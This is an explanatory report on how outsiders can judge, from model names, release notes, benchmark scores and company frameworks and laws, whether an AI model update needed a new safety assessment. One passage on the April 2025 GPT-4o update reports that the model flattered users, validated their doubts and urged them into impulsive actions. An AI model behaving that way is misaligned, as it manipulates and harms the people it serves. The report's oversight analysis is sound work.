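# Judging from public signals whether an AI model update needed a new safety assessment

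## What outsiders are trying to find out, and what they cannot see

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company sets by training and runs on servers for its customers. Companies keep changing these models after release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Many of the leading developers have published their own rules for when they must retest a changed model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and California and the European Union have added requirements.

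Companies release some AI model updates with a long safety report and others with two lines of release notes or nothing. When there is no report, people outside the company try to work out whether the update needed a new assessment and whether the company carried one out. They rely on model names, prices, speeds, public test scores and the company's own statements, because most of the facts that would settle these questions are not public.

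### What an update can consist of

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest stage produces a base model, which has learned from a great deal of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then shapes it for use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. Staff first fine-tune the base model on ideal answers that people or existing models wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts and a set of reward signals rates them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

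An update can start from a new base model, which can change almost everything the model knows and can do. Or the company can keep the base model and repeat the post-training with different data or reward signals. The GPT-4o updates all involved new post-training, often with many small adjustments that staff tested individually and then combined.

A company can also change how a model performs without changing its weights, by altering its scaffold or settings. A scaffold is software around a model that, for example, gives it tools or runs it many times in parallel and picks the best answer. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, thinks for longer than o3 and beat it in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say it uses the same underlying model and refer readers to o3's safety documentation. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally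 shortened the "Extended" setting as well. It corrected the error on 4 February.

A single line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before whatever the user types, can also affect a model's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a line telling its coding product to keep the text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

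The serving software underneath all this routes requests to machines and performs the calculations. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for customers of its API, the interface for other people's programs. The entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* reads, "Model and model weights are unchanged." InfoQ (2025) reported on three bugs in serving software that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Users who complained were right that the answers had got worse, but Anthropic traced the problem to infrastructure alone.

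Outsiders can find it hard to tell these causes apart. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at fitting its tone to the context. On 10 February, it announced an "update" to the same model to make its tone more measured and, again, better suited to the context. OpenAI did not explain in the February note how it made the change. But according to that day's changelog, it pointed the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest at the newer model, so new weights are the more likely explanation.

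A model name can refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, which customers can request to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a name that the company can point to a different snapshot at any time. On OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the reference page for a model from July 2026, the alias gpt-5.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the alias chat-latest moved to newer models on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August of that year. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Even a snapshot guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic may still change the router, the safety classifiers (separate filters on inputs and outputs) and the sampling logic that picks each next word, and any of these changes can shift behaviour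 slightly.

### Frameworks, system cards and the life of a test result

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and containing severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for biology as an example. A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic relevant training) create a known biological threat.

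Nine of the policies also cover when testing must happen. The reassessment trigger is the condition under which a changed model must be tested again. It is different from a capability threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. An update may require a full assessment even if the assessment then finds the model far below every threshold. A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests and risk analysis that the framework prescribes.

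The public usually learns of an assessment through a system card (some companies call it a "model card"), the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches". Smaller updates therefore routinely go without one, so a missing card is weak evidence of missing tests. A published card doesn't give the whole record either. Under Anthropic's late-2025 framework, some staff would see a minimally redacted version of the company's internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, while the public would get summaries. Developers also write their own cards, which readers have criticized. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, argues that Anthropic's card overstates how far anyone can verify it and understates the seriousness of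 some safety regressions.

Any of these results applies to the version that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers freeze the weights before the evaluation, so testers examine the same model that users will get, and the result stays valid until the next update.

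That is, if anything, a little generous, because a score depends on the scaffold as well as the weights. METR points out that fine-tuning, better prompts and agent software can all raise what a model can do. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound and commits the company to testing with the best scaffolds available. Such testing also lets a developer argue that an old result applies to a new product. If the original tests drew out as much capability as a skilled attacker could, a new scaffold should not add much. The argument is reasonable when the tests were that thorough, but outsiders can seldom check whether they were.

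It is weaker for new weights, even when the company wanted only a small change. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a snapshot of its o4-mini model to improve the length of answers, then withdrew it within a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

### Four questions inside one accusation

The complaint that a company has "shipped an untested model" runs together four questions:

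- Did the model change?
- What kind of change was it?
- Did the change meet a reassessment trigger?
- Did the company do the assessment?

Whether a model changed, whether the change required a full safety assessment, and whether the company ran one are separate questions, as an invented case shows. A company sells a model, Heron, and its framework requires a full assessment whenever an update or a new product brings a material gain in dangerous abilities. In May the company repeats Heron's post-training to make it less wordy and points the alias at the new snapshot without announcing it. Users notice within hours, but no system card appears. Inside the company, a short automated test has found no gain in ability, so the framework does not require a full assessment. The safety team has run one anyway because it wanted fresh figures.

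In September the company launches Heron Max at ten times the price. It runs the May snapshot thirty times on each question, with unchanged weights, and returns the best answer. Heron Max can plan laboratory work that Heron could not. That gain is material under the framework, but nobody runs the assessment. An outsider who only checks whether the model changed without a new card would wrongly accuse the company in May and miss the skipped assessment in September.

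### Who is looking, and from how far away

The people who make these inferences have different levels of access to the evidence. The Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, campaigns to hold companies to their published commitments. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have made the safeguards necessary. OpenAI based this finding on proxy tests and "internal expert judgments". Outsiders can argue about the framework's wording, but they cannot read those judgments.

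Journalists work mostly from what companies have not published. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, although critics read its public commitments as requiring one. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o but planned no technical report on it. GPT-4o had shown some risks, but below the level at which OpenAI would have considered it unsafe to release. Fortune wrote that it was "unknown" whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level.

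Forum authors and newsletter writers often notice a gap first, because they read system cards closely and run their own tests. Academics can do this more systematically. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, a tool that repeatedly puts more than 400 social issues to models and records what they refuse to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the tool can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. A change in refusals does not establish a gain in dangerous ability, but the method needs no cooperation from the company. Some panels grade whole companies, but these grades are too coarse to reveal anything about one update. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C in its safety index of July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety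 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Nearly all of these people lack the weights of the two versions, which would let them compare the models directly. They also lack the training records, which would show whether the company had used a new base model and how much post-training it had added. Internal test results would show the gain in capability, and minutes of decisions would show whether anyone had considered the trigger and why they had decided that it did or did not apply, but nearly all outsiders lack these too.

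Evaluators such as METR sometimes see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to other non-public information. But a company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. The exercise covered the risks of AI agents working inside the companies, and METR deliberately did not tie it to particular releases, so even the best-placed outsiders were not checking whether a given update had received its assessment.

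### Two ways of being wrong

A false alarm reports an omitted assessment that the rules did not require, or that did take place. A miss overlooks a real omission.

A false alarm first harms the company, and the harm can now be legal. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and Nolan put the possible penalties in the millions of dollars. A false alarm also harms the accuser, whose next warning will be taken less seriously. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, is a small example. Readers pointed out that "Pro" was probably a scaffold on a model that did have a system card, and that others, including the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had raised the same issue about o3-pro. Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction and conceded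 that they should have looked harder into what the Pro models are. They kept their recommendations, arguing that the more capable system is the one to measure.

A miss draws less attention. People go on using a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured, researchers' picture of current risk goes out of date, and the developer learns that it can skip the assessment without consequences. How much harm follows depends on what the update changed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some idea of what can go wrong, although it was not strictly a miss, since OpenAI reviewed the model before release. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. Its standard tests looked good and trial users liked the result, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. After release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them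 into impulsive actions, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The company began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished.

The fault came to light that quickly because it showed in ordinary conversation. A gain in the ability to plan a cyberattack or grow a pathogen would not come to light this way, because very few users ask for such things, and those who do have no reason to report that the answers have improved.

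## What the frameworks and laws say requires a new assessment

A full assessment takes time and money. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can include laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. A company that updates its models every few weeks is unlikely to repeat all of this each time, so its framework needs a rule for which updates require a full assessment. The first rules were numerical. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced most of the numbers with phrases such as "significantly more capable". California and the European Union now penalise breaches of duties that depend on similar phrases.

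### The numbers companies started with

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This would include "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. Better methods get more out of each calculation, so raw computation understates progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a company that triples its training computation and makes its methods three times as efficient. Its effective compute rises ninefold, meaning the old methods would have needed nine times the original computation to get the same result.

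In version 1.0 of its framework, published on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, set the interval at "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition of that version, used these two figures to define when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. Both companies counted months as well as computation because post-training can improve a model considerably with little extra computation. A model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor, released a few weeks later, would have needed new tests at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

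Testing at every fourfold step is safe only if the company knows that a model that passes one test will stay below the capability threshold until the next. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer. The company later admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict whether a model would stay below the threshold.

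A numerical trigger clearly defines a breach, but outsiders may still be unable to detect one. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out, a lapse it found and published itself. Companies usually keep their training computation secret, and even they can only estimate the gain from better methods.

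Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. There was also a technical reason to move away from compute triggers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training" as before, and a trigger based on compute will miss some of these gains. That doesn't explain why the calendar triggers were removed too. None of the three companies' current frameworks sets a numerical threshold for how much an update must improve a model to require a full assessment.

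### What the current texts require

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, commits the company to assessing any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.

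A footnote to that example, however, covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already found to be below its "High" threshold. These will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

The word "unexpectedly" makes this trigger hard to apply from outside. On a natural reading, a release that OpenAI expects to be much stronger is a new frontier model and gets a full assessment anyway, while a routine update gets one only if it surprises the company. A large benchmark delta, meaning a difference between two versions' scores on the same test, is evidence of a significant increase, but an outsider must also show that OpenAI didn't expect it or that the update was really a new frontier model. In ambiguous cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the final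 decision on whether the framework applies.

OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached "Critical", the threshold above "High". Anyone judging one of its newest models should therefore check which version was in force.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to carrying out a new risk assessment and updating its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's first example is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities.

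Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an EU rule.

When OpenAI relies on the exemption for an upcoming model, outsiders don't know its release plans, but they can check a month later whether the stronger model came out.

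Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published on 17 April. The company conducts a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. A later version needs another only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. For example, a later version could become much better at translation without needing a full assessment.

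Google DeepMind runs what it calls material capability change assessments on checkpoints (saved states of the model) after a post-training run to find out how much the model has changed. These assessments use the model's provenance, size, modality (the kind of material it handles, such as text or images) and scores on general benchmarks. Outsiders can see a new modality and run many of the same benchmarks, but they usually have to infer the provenance and size. They can attempt a rough judgment of whether performance rose materially, but they have much less evidence of what the company believed about the risk.

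Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, effective from 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, rather than with each release. Between reports, it must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of an individual model in two situations. One is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are those from chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

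The other situation involves a model that Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic determines that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days from that determination to publish. A model could therefore be in use for months before the 30 days begin.

Anthropic issued five editions of this policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the May edition changed the approach to off-cycle analyses. An accusation that a release violated the policy has to be based on the edition that applied on the day of the release.

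### Which model is the baseline

Outsiders usually compare an update with the version it replaced. The frameworks often use a different baseline.

Google DeepMind compares a later version with the last checkpoint that received a full assessment, so small gains add up until the model needs a new assessment. Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases five updates, each scoring two points higher than the one before on some test. No single step looks material, but the fifth update is ten points above the assessed model. An outsider who compared the fifth update only with the fourth would miss this.

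Anthropic's baseline is every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, and an ordinary system card counts as a public analysis. Its smaller, cheaper models can therefore improve a great deal without triggering an off-cycle analysis, as long as they don't significantly overtake the strongest model it has analysed. The next Risk Report would still cover them. A sensible argument for this is that if Anthropic can sell a stronger model safely, a weaker one should not add much risk, but this assumes that the weaker model's safeguards are about as good.

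OpenAI applies similar reasoning when it makes an exception for risks that an existing safeguards report already addresses. Once OpenAI has safeguards in place for a model at the High threshold in biology, an update can get better at biology without necessarily creating a risk that the old report doesn't cover. An update can therefore make a large, real gain on a benchmark over its immediate predecessor without triggering a full assessment.

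### Changes outside the weights and releases with few users

The three frameworks differ in how they treat gains made without new training, such as those of Heron Max, the invented product that runs an old snapshot thirty times.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering it. The framework covers any significant change in a model's deployment conditions, such as "significant new features", that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Heron Max would plausibly qualify, because it can plan laboratory work that Heron could not. OpenAI might still reply that its original tests of Heron were thorough enough to cover the new product. The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro is also about whether earlier tests cover a new product.

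Google DeepMind runs its change assessments after post-training, and Heron Max involved no post-training. The company relies instead on the earlier full assessment, in which it tries to use scaffolds and computing power similar to what future products will probably use. Anthropic's off-cycle duty applies to the public deployment of "a model", and thirty runs of an old snapshot arguably aren't a new model.

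The frameworks also treat releases with few or no outside users differently. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. A preview open to everyone would not easily fit that example. OpenAI applies its framework to agents used only by its own staff if those agents represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Anthropic's 30-day rule covers some internal models, and the table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on coverage of unreleased models. Such notes may be the only public information about most internal systems.

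### The short test before the long one

A company can't know that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain unless it measures the update. It can do this with a light-touch evaluation, a short and mostly automated test that helps it decide whether a full assessment is needed.

The three companies have made different commitments to such tests. Google DeepMind writes that it conducts its change assessments and "may" add lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below its thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, but a routine update may be covered only if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent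 screening step for its off-cycle analyses.

Light-touch evaluations can mislead the company. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new capability threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. A company therefore needs to do more work after a high score, but usually stops after a low one. Tests of general ability might also miss a narrow gain. For example, a company could fine-tune a model on virology papers and barely change its scores in mathematics or coding.

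When an update comes without a system card, the company may have run a light-touch evaluation, found no material change and stopped there, as its framework allows. It may also have run no tests at all. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because none of the three companies promises to publish the results of a light-touch evaluation that finds nothing. Even the results of a full assessment may stay private, because OpenAI promises in its framework to publish them only for "major deployments".

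### What California can require and penalise

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so post-training can bring a model under the law even if its first training run stayed below the threshold.

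California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a statutory phrase quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. They can put all of this in a system card.

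*California SB 53* (2025) doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. Google DeepMind does this with its two-part test for whether a later version is a "substantial modification". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't use California's phrase. Its closest passage covers material changes to capabilities, and OpenAI limits that passage to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

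SB 53 doesn't list changes that require new tests. It holds large developers to their own frameworks, so whether an untested update is illegal depends mainly on how the company worded its framework. It also depends on which document the company chose as its framework under the law. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, but the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. So an outsider could show that a company broke its best-known safety policy without showing that it broke the law.

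According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), noncompliance can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek. Large developers also risk a penalty for materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

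Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The act protects whistleblowers who report violations but gives officials no specific power to examine a model for themselves.

### What the European Commission can require and penalise

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from such models. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance. These can depend on elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation used to produce answers, or the tools the model can use. Some of these can change without altering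 the model's weights, so a product like Heron Max could reach a trigger point without any new training.

Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This is the clearest rule on timing in any of these texts, although it applies only once the company has those grounds.

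The Code also explains "similarly safe or safer", the phrase OpenAI's third exemption is based on. The signatory compares the model with a reference model that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The risk scenarios must not be materially different, and the model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The signatory must also not know of any other difference that could be expected to raise the risk. If independent tests show that an update clearly beats its predecessor on relevant benchmarks, the exemption is doubtful, provided that the predecessor was the reference model. The company doesn't have to tell the public which model it chose.

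The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a change by the original developer differently from the same change by another company. Anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run starts, even after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which would be 10^26 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^26. So the size of the training run doesn't determine whether OpenAI takes on new duties when it updates one of its own models. Its existing duty to keep the model's risk assessment up to date applies to updates of any size.

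The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can also be fined for refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission can therefore obtain evidence that outsiders lack, but little of it may become public. Companies send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks.

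### Triggers that depend on what the company concluded

If a trigger depends only on how capable a model is, outsiders can test the model and argue about the result. Anthropic's trigger for public releases also depends on the company's own judgment, because it applies to a model "that we determine is" significantly more capable. If independent testers found that an Anthropic update beat every model the company has publicly analysed by a wide margin, they would have good evidence that Anthropic should have made that determination, but not that it did. Read literally, the policy requires an analysis only after the company has reached that conclusion, so Anthropic would not breach it if its staff looked at the same evidence and disagreed.

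This reading would also let a company avoid the duty by never asking the question. A fairer reading is that Anthropic has promised to consider the question honestly each time it releases a model, and a court might well agree. The accuser would then have to show that nobody considered it, or that those who did were dishonest. The evidence for either would be in internal messages and minutes.

A dispute from November 2026 shows the limits of outside evidence. It concerned the capability threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which under Anthropic's policy also depends on the company's determination. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's conclusion that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.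 This is close to the doubling in the rate of progress that the policy describes, but Anthropic had specified in the July edition that it would not count the threshold as met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been while the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. METR's estimate therefore gives grounds for thinking that Anthropic judged badly, but it does not contradict what Anthropic determined.

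Anthropic announced its own determination that same week. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic still said that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Outsiders could date the new position because the company disclosed it to investors.

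A company's own statements are the best public evidence that it made a determination. If it announced that a model was significantly more capable than anything it had analysed before and then published no analysis, an accuser could quote the announcement, but the company might reply that it meant the phrase as marketing.

When a company publishes an assessment, outsiders often can't tell whether a trigger required it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports new tests for biological risk and automated research, and calls the model the company's most capable. Anthropic may have determined that the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, or it may have published the results as a matter of routine.

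OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the EU Code use the wording "reasonable grounds to believe", which makes it easier for outsiders to challenge a company's decision. They can argue that public test results gave the company such grounds, whatever its staff concluded. But the company may have had better evidence to the contrary.

People with inside access can more easily establish a breach, though some of them have a limited role. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers focus on whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Regulators who can demand documents and employees willing to report what they have seen are therefore better placed than the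 reviewers to establish a breach.

The table groups the main triggers by what determines whether they apply. Triggers that depend on both a model's capability and the company's judgment are listed under whichever is harder to check from outside.

| What decides | Trigger | Public trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| A number | OpenAI, 2023: more than 2× effective compute (or a major algorithmic breakthrough) | Outside estimates of training computation |
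| A number | Google DeepMind, 2024: 6× effective compute; three months of fine-tuning progress | Outside estimates of computation; release dates |
| A number | Anthropic, version 2: 4× effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | Outside estimates of computation; dates of published assessments |
| A number | Anthropic, current: a Risk Report every three to six months | A dated report, or a visible gap |
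| A number | OpenAI, current: a decision every six months on whether to update a model's report | Usually none if the company decides against an update |
| Capability | OpenAI: an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant increase | Benchmark scores; a system card or addendum for a major deployment |
| Capability | OpenAI and the EU Code: reasonable grounds to believe that a change has undermined the case for accepting the risks | Benchmark scores; perhaps a published summary or system card |
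| The developer's determination | OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group's decision in ambiguous cases | None unless the company or an employee discloses it |
| The developer's determination | Google DeepMind: a material increase that the company believes could undermine its case for accepting the risks | Benchmark scores and new modalities for the increase; a published explanation for the belief |
| The developer's determination | Anthropic: a public model that it determines is significantly more capable | A separate analysis or a system card; statements at launch |
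| The developer's determination | Anthropic: an internal model that it determines could pose significantly greater risks | An analysis within 30 days; a passage in a later Risk Report |
| The developer's determination | California: a "substantially modified" model, by the developer's own criteria | A transparency report on the company's website |

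## Establishing that the model behind a name has changed

A complaint about an untested update fails if there was no update. Outsiders usually start with the names, notices and version numbers that developers publish, and can measure the model's output when these are missing or doubtful.

### Names, notices and version fields

A new entry in a developer's list of models shows that the company now offers something under a new name, but not that the weights are new. For example, o3-pro was o3 with more time to think. Outsiders can infer even less from the lack of a new entry, because a company can point an alias to a different model without announcing it. OpenAI's July and August versions of GPT-5.6 shared one name.

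Companies make different promises about their fixed names. OpenAI's snapshots are meant to keep behaviour consistent, while Anthropic's fix only the weights. Google divides the names of its Gemini models into four kinds:

- A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to a specific model. Stable models "usually don't change".
- A preview name points to a model that Google may retire after at least two weeks' notice. Some of these names contain a date, as in gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025.
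- A "latest" name, such as gemini-flash-latest, is an alias. Google moves it with every new release of that type of model and emails customers two weeks beforehand.
- An experimental name points to a model that Google is trying out. Google doesn't promise to keep the model unchanged or available.

Even a stable name can later point to a different model. In July 2026, Google's documentation gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name. By 8 October, Google (2026) had deprecated that model and was sending requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. Programs using the old name kept working but got their answers from the new model.

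Google has since made a bigger change of this kind. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, shows that since 1 December requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, which belongs to a later generation and a different product line. Google gave four weeks' notice, but a researcher who missed it and tested "Gemini 2.5 Pro" on 2 December would have published results for the wrong model.

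Two services from one company can also handle the same model name differently. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically fails with an error, according to Google's documentation. This is less convenient for customers, but it makes clear that the old model is no longer answering.

Some APIs also attach a version field to each response, naming the model that produced it. This is usually the best of the easily checked signs because it applies to that particular response. The field is still the company's own claim, and it helps only customers who check it.

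### The Gemini preview that moved

In spring 2025, developers could use a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro called gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, after its date of 25 March. Google released a successor, preview-05-06, on 6 May. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), a post by a Google product manager, mostly described the new version's better coding. Near the end, Kilpatrick added that developers didn't need to do anything because the 03-25 name "now points to the most recent version".

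Many developers had taken the date in the model's name to mean that the model would stay fixed. They complained on Google's developer forum in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread started by the user H_Express. One customer who requested the 03-25 model got answers that broke off early and spent hours looking for a mistake in the code. The version field in the responses showed 05-06. The customer had assumed that requesting an unavailable model would produce an error.

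Google had not redirected every name with that date. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) reports that on 7 May the version field of the free experimental version, exp-03-25, still gave the March date. The poster guessed that Google had suspended the redirection, but another user explained that the redirection applied only to the paid preview.

Google soon paused free access to the model, which also paused the experimental version. Some of the developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* then looked for the March model on Vertex AI. To avoid relying on the version field there, they compared the text, length and word probabilities of the answers, with the random seed fixed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word choice, set to zero. The 03-25 preview gave completely different results from the 05-06 preview and identical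 results to the experimental March version. If Google had redirected the 03-25 name on Vertex AI too, the two previews should have matched, so the developers were probably right that the March model was still running there.

The developers called the switch silent, which is a little unfair because Google announced it publicly that day. But the announcement was one sentence in a post about coding, and anyone who missed it had good reason to trust the date in the model's name.

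The redirection could also have spoiled a comparison between the two models. One participant in the thread pointed to a public test of how well models recall long works of fiction, in which the two preview names had nearly identical scores while the experimental March version kept its much higher score. Because both preview names led to the May model, an outsider who tested only those two would have concluded that the update had changed nothing.

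Google replied after eight days that it would take the feedback on dated names into account. It later also redirected the 05-06 name, this time to gemini-2.5-pro, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

### How to test for a change statistically

Outsiders can test a model's output without relying on its name or any notice of a change. An unchanged model will often answer the same question differently, because the software picks each word or part of a word partly at random. A single different answer is therefore no evidence of a new model. The tester has to compare many answers from before the suspected change with many from after it.

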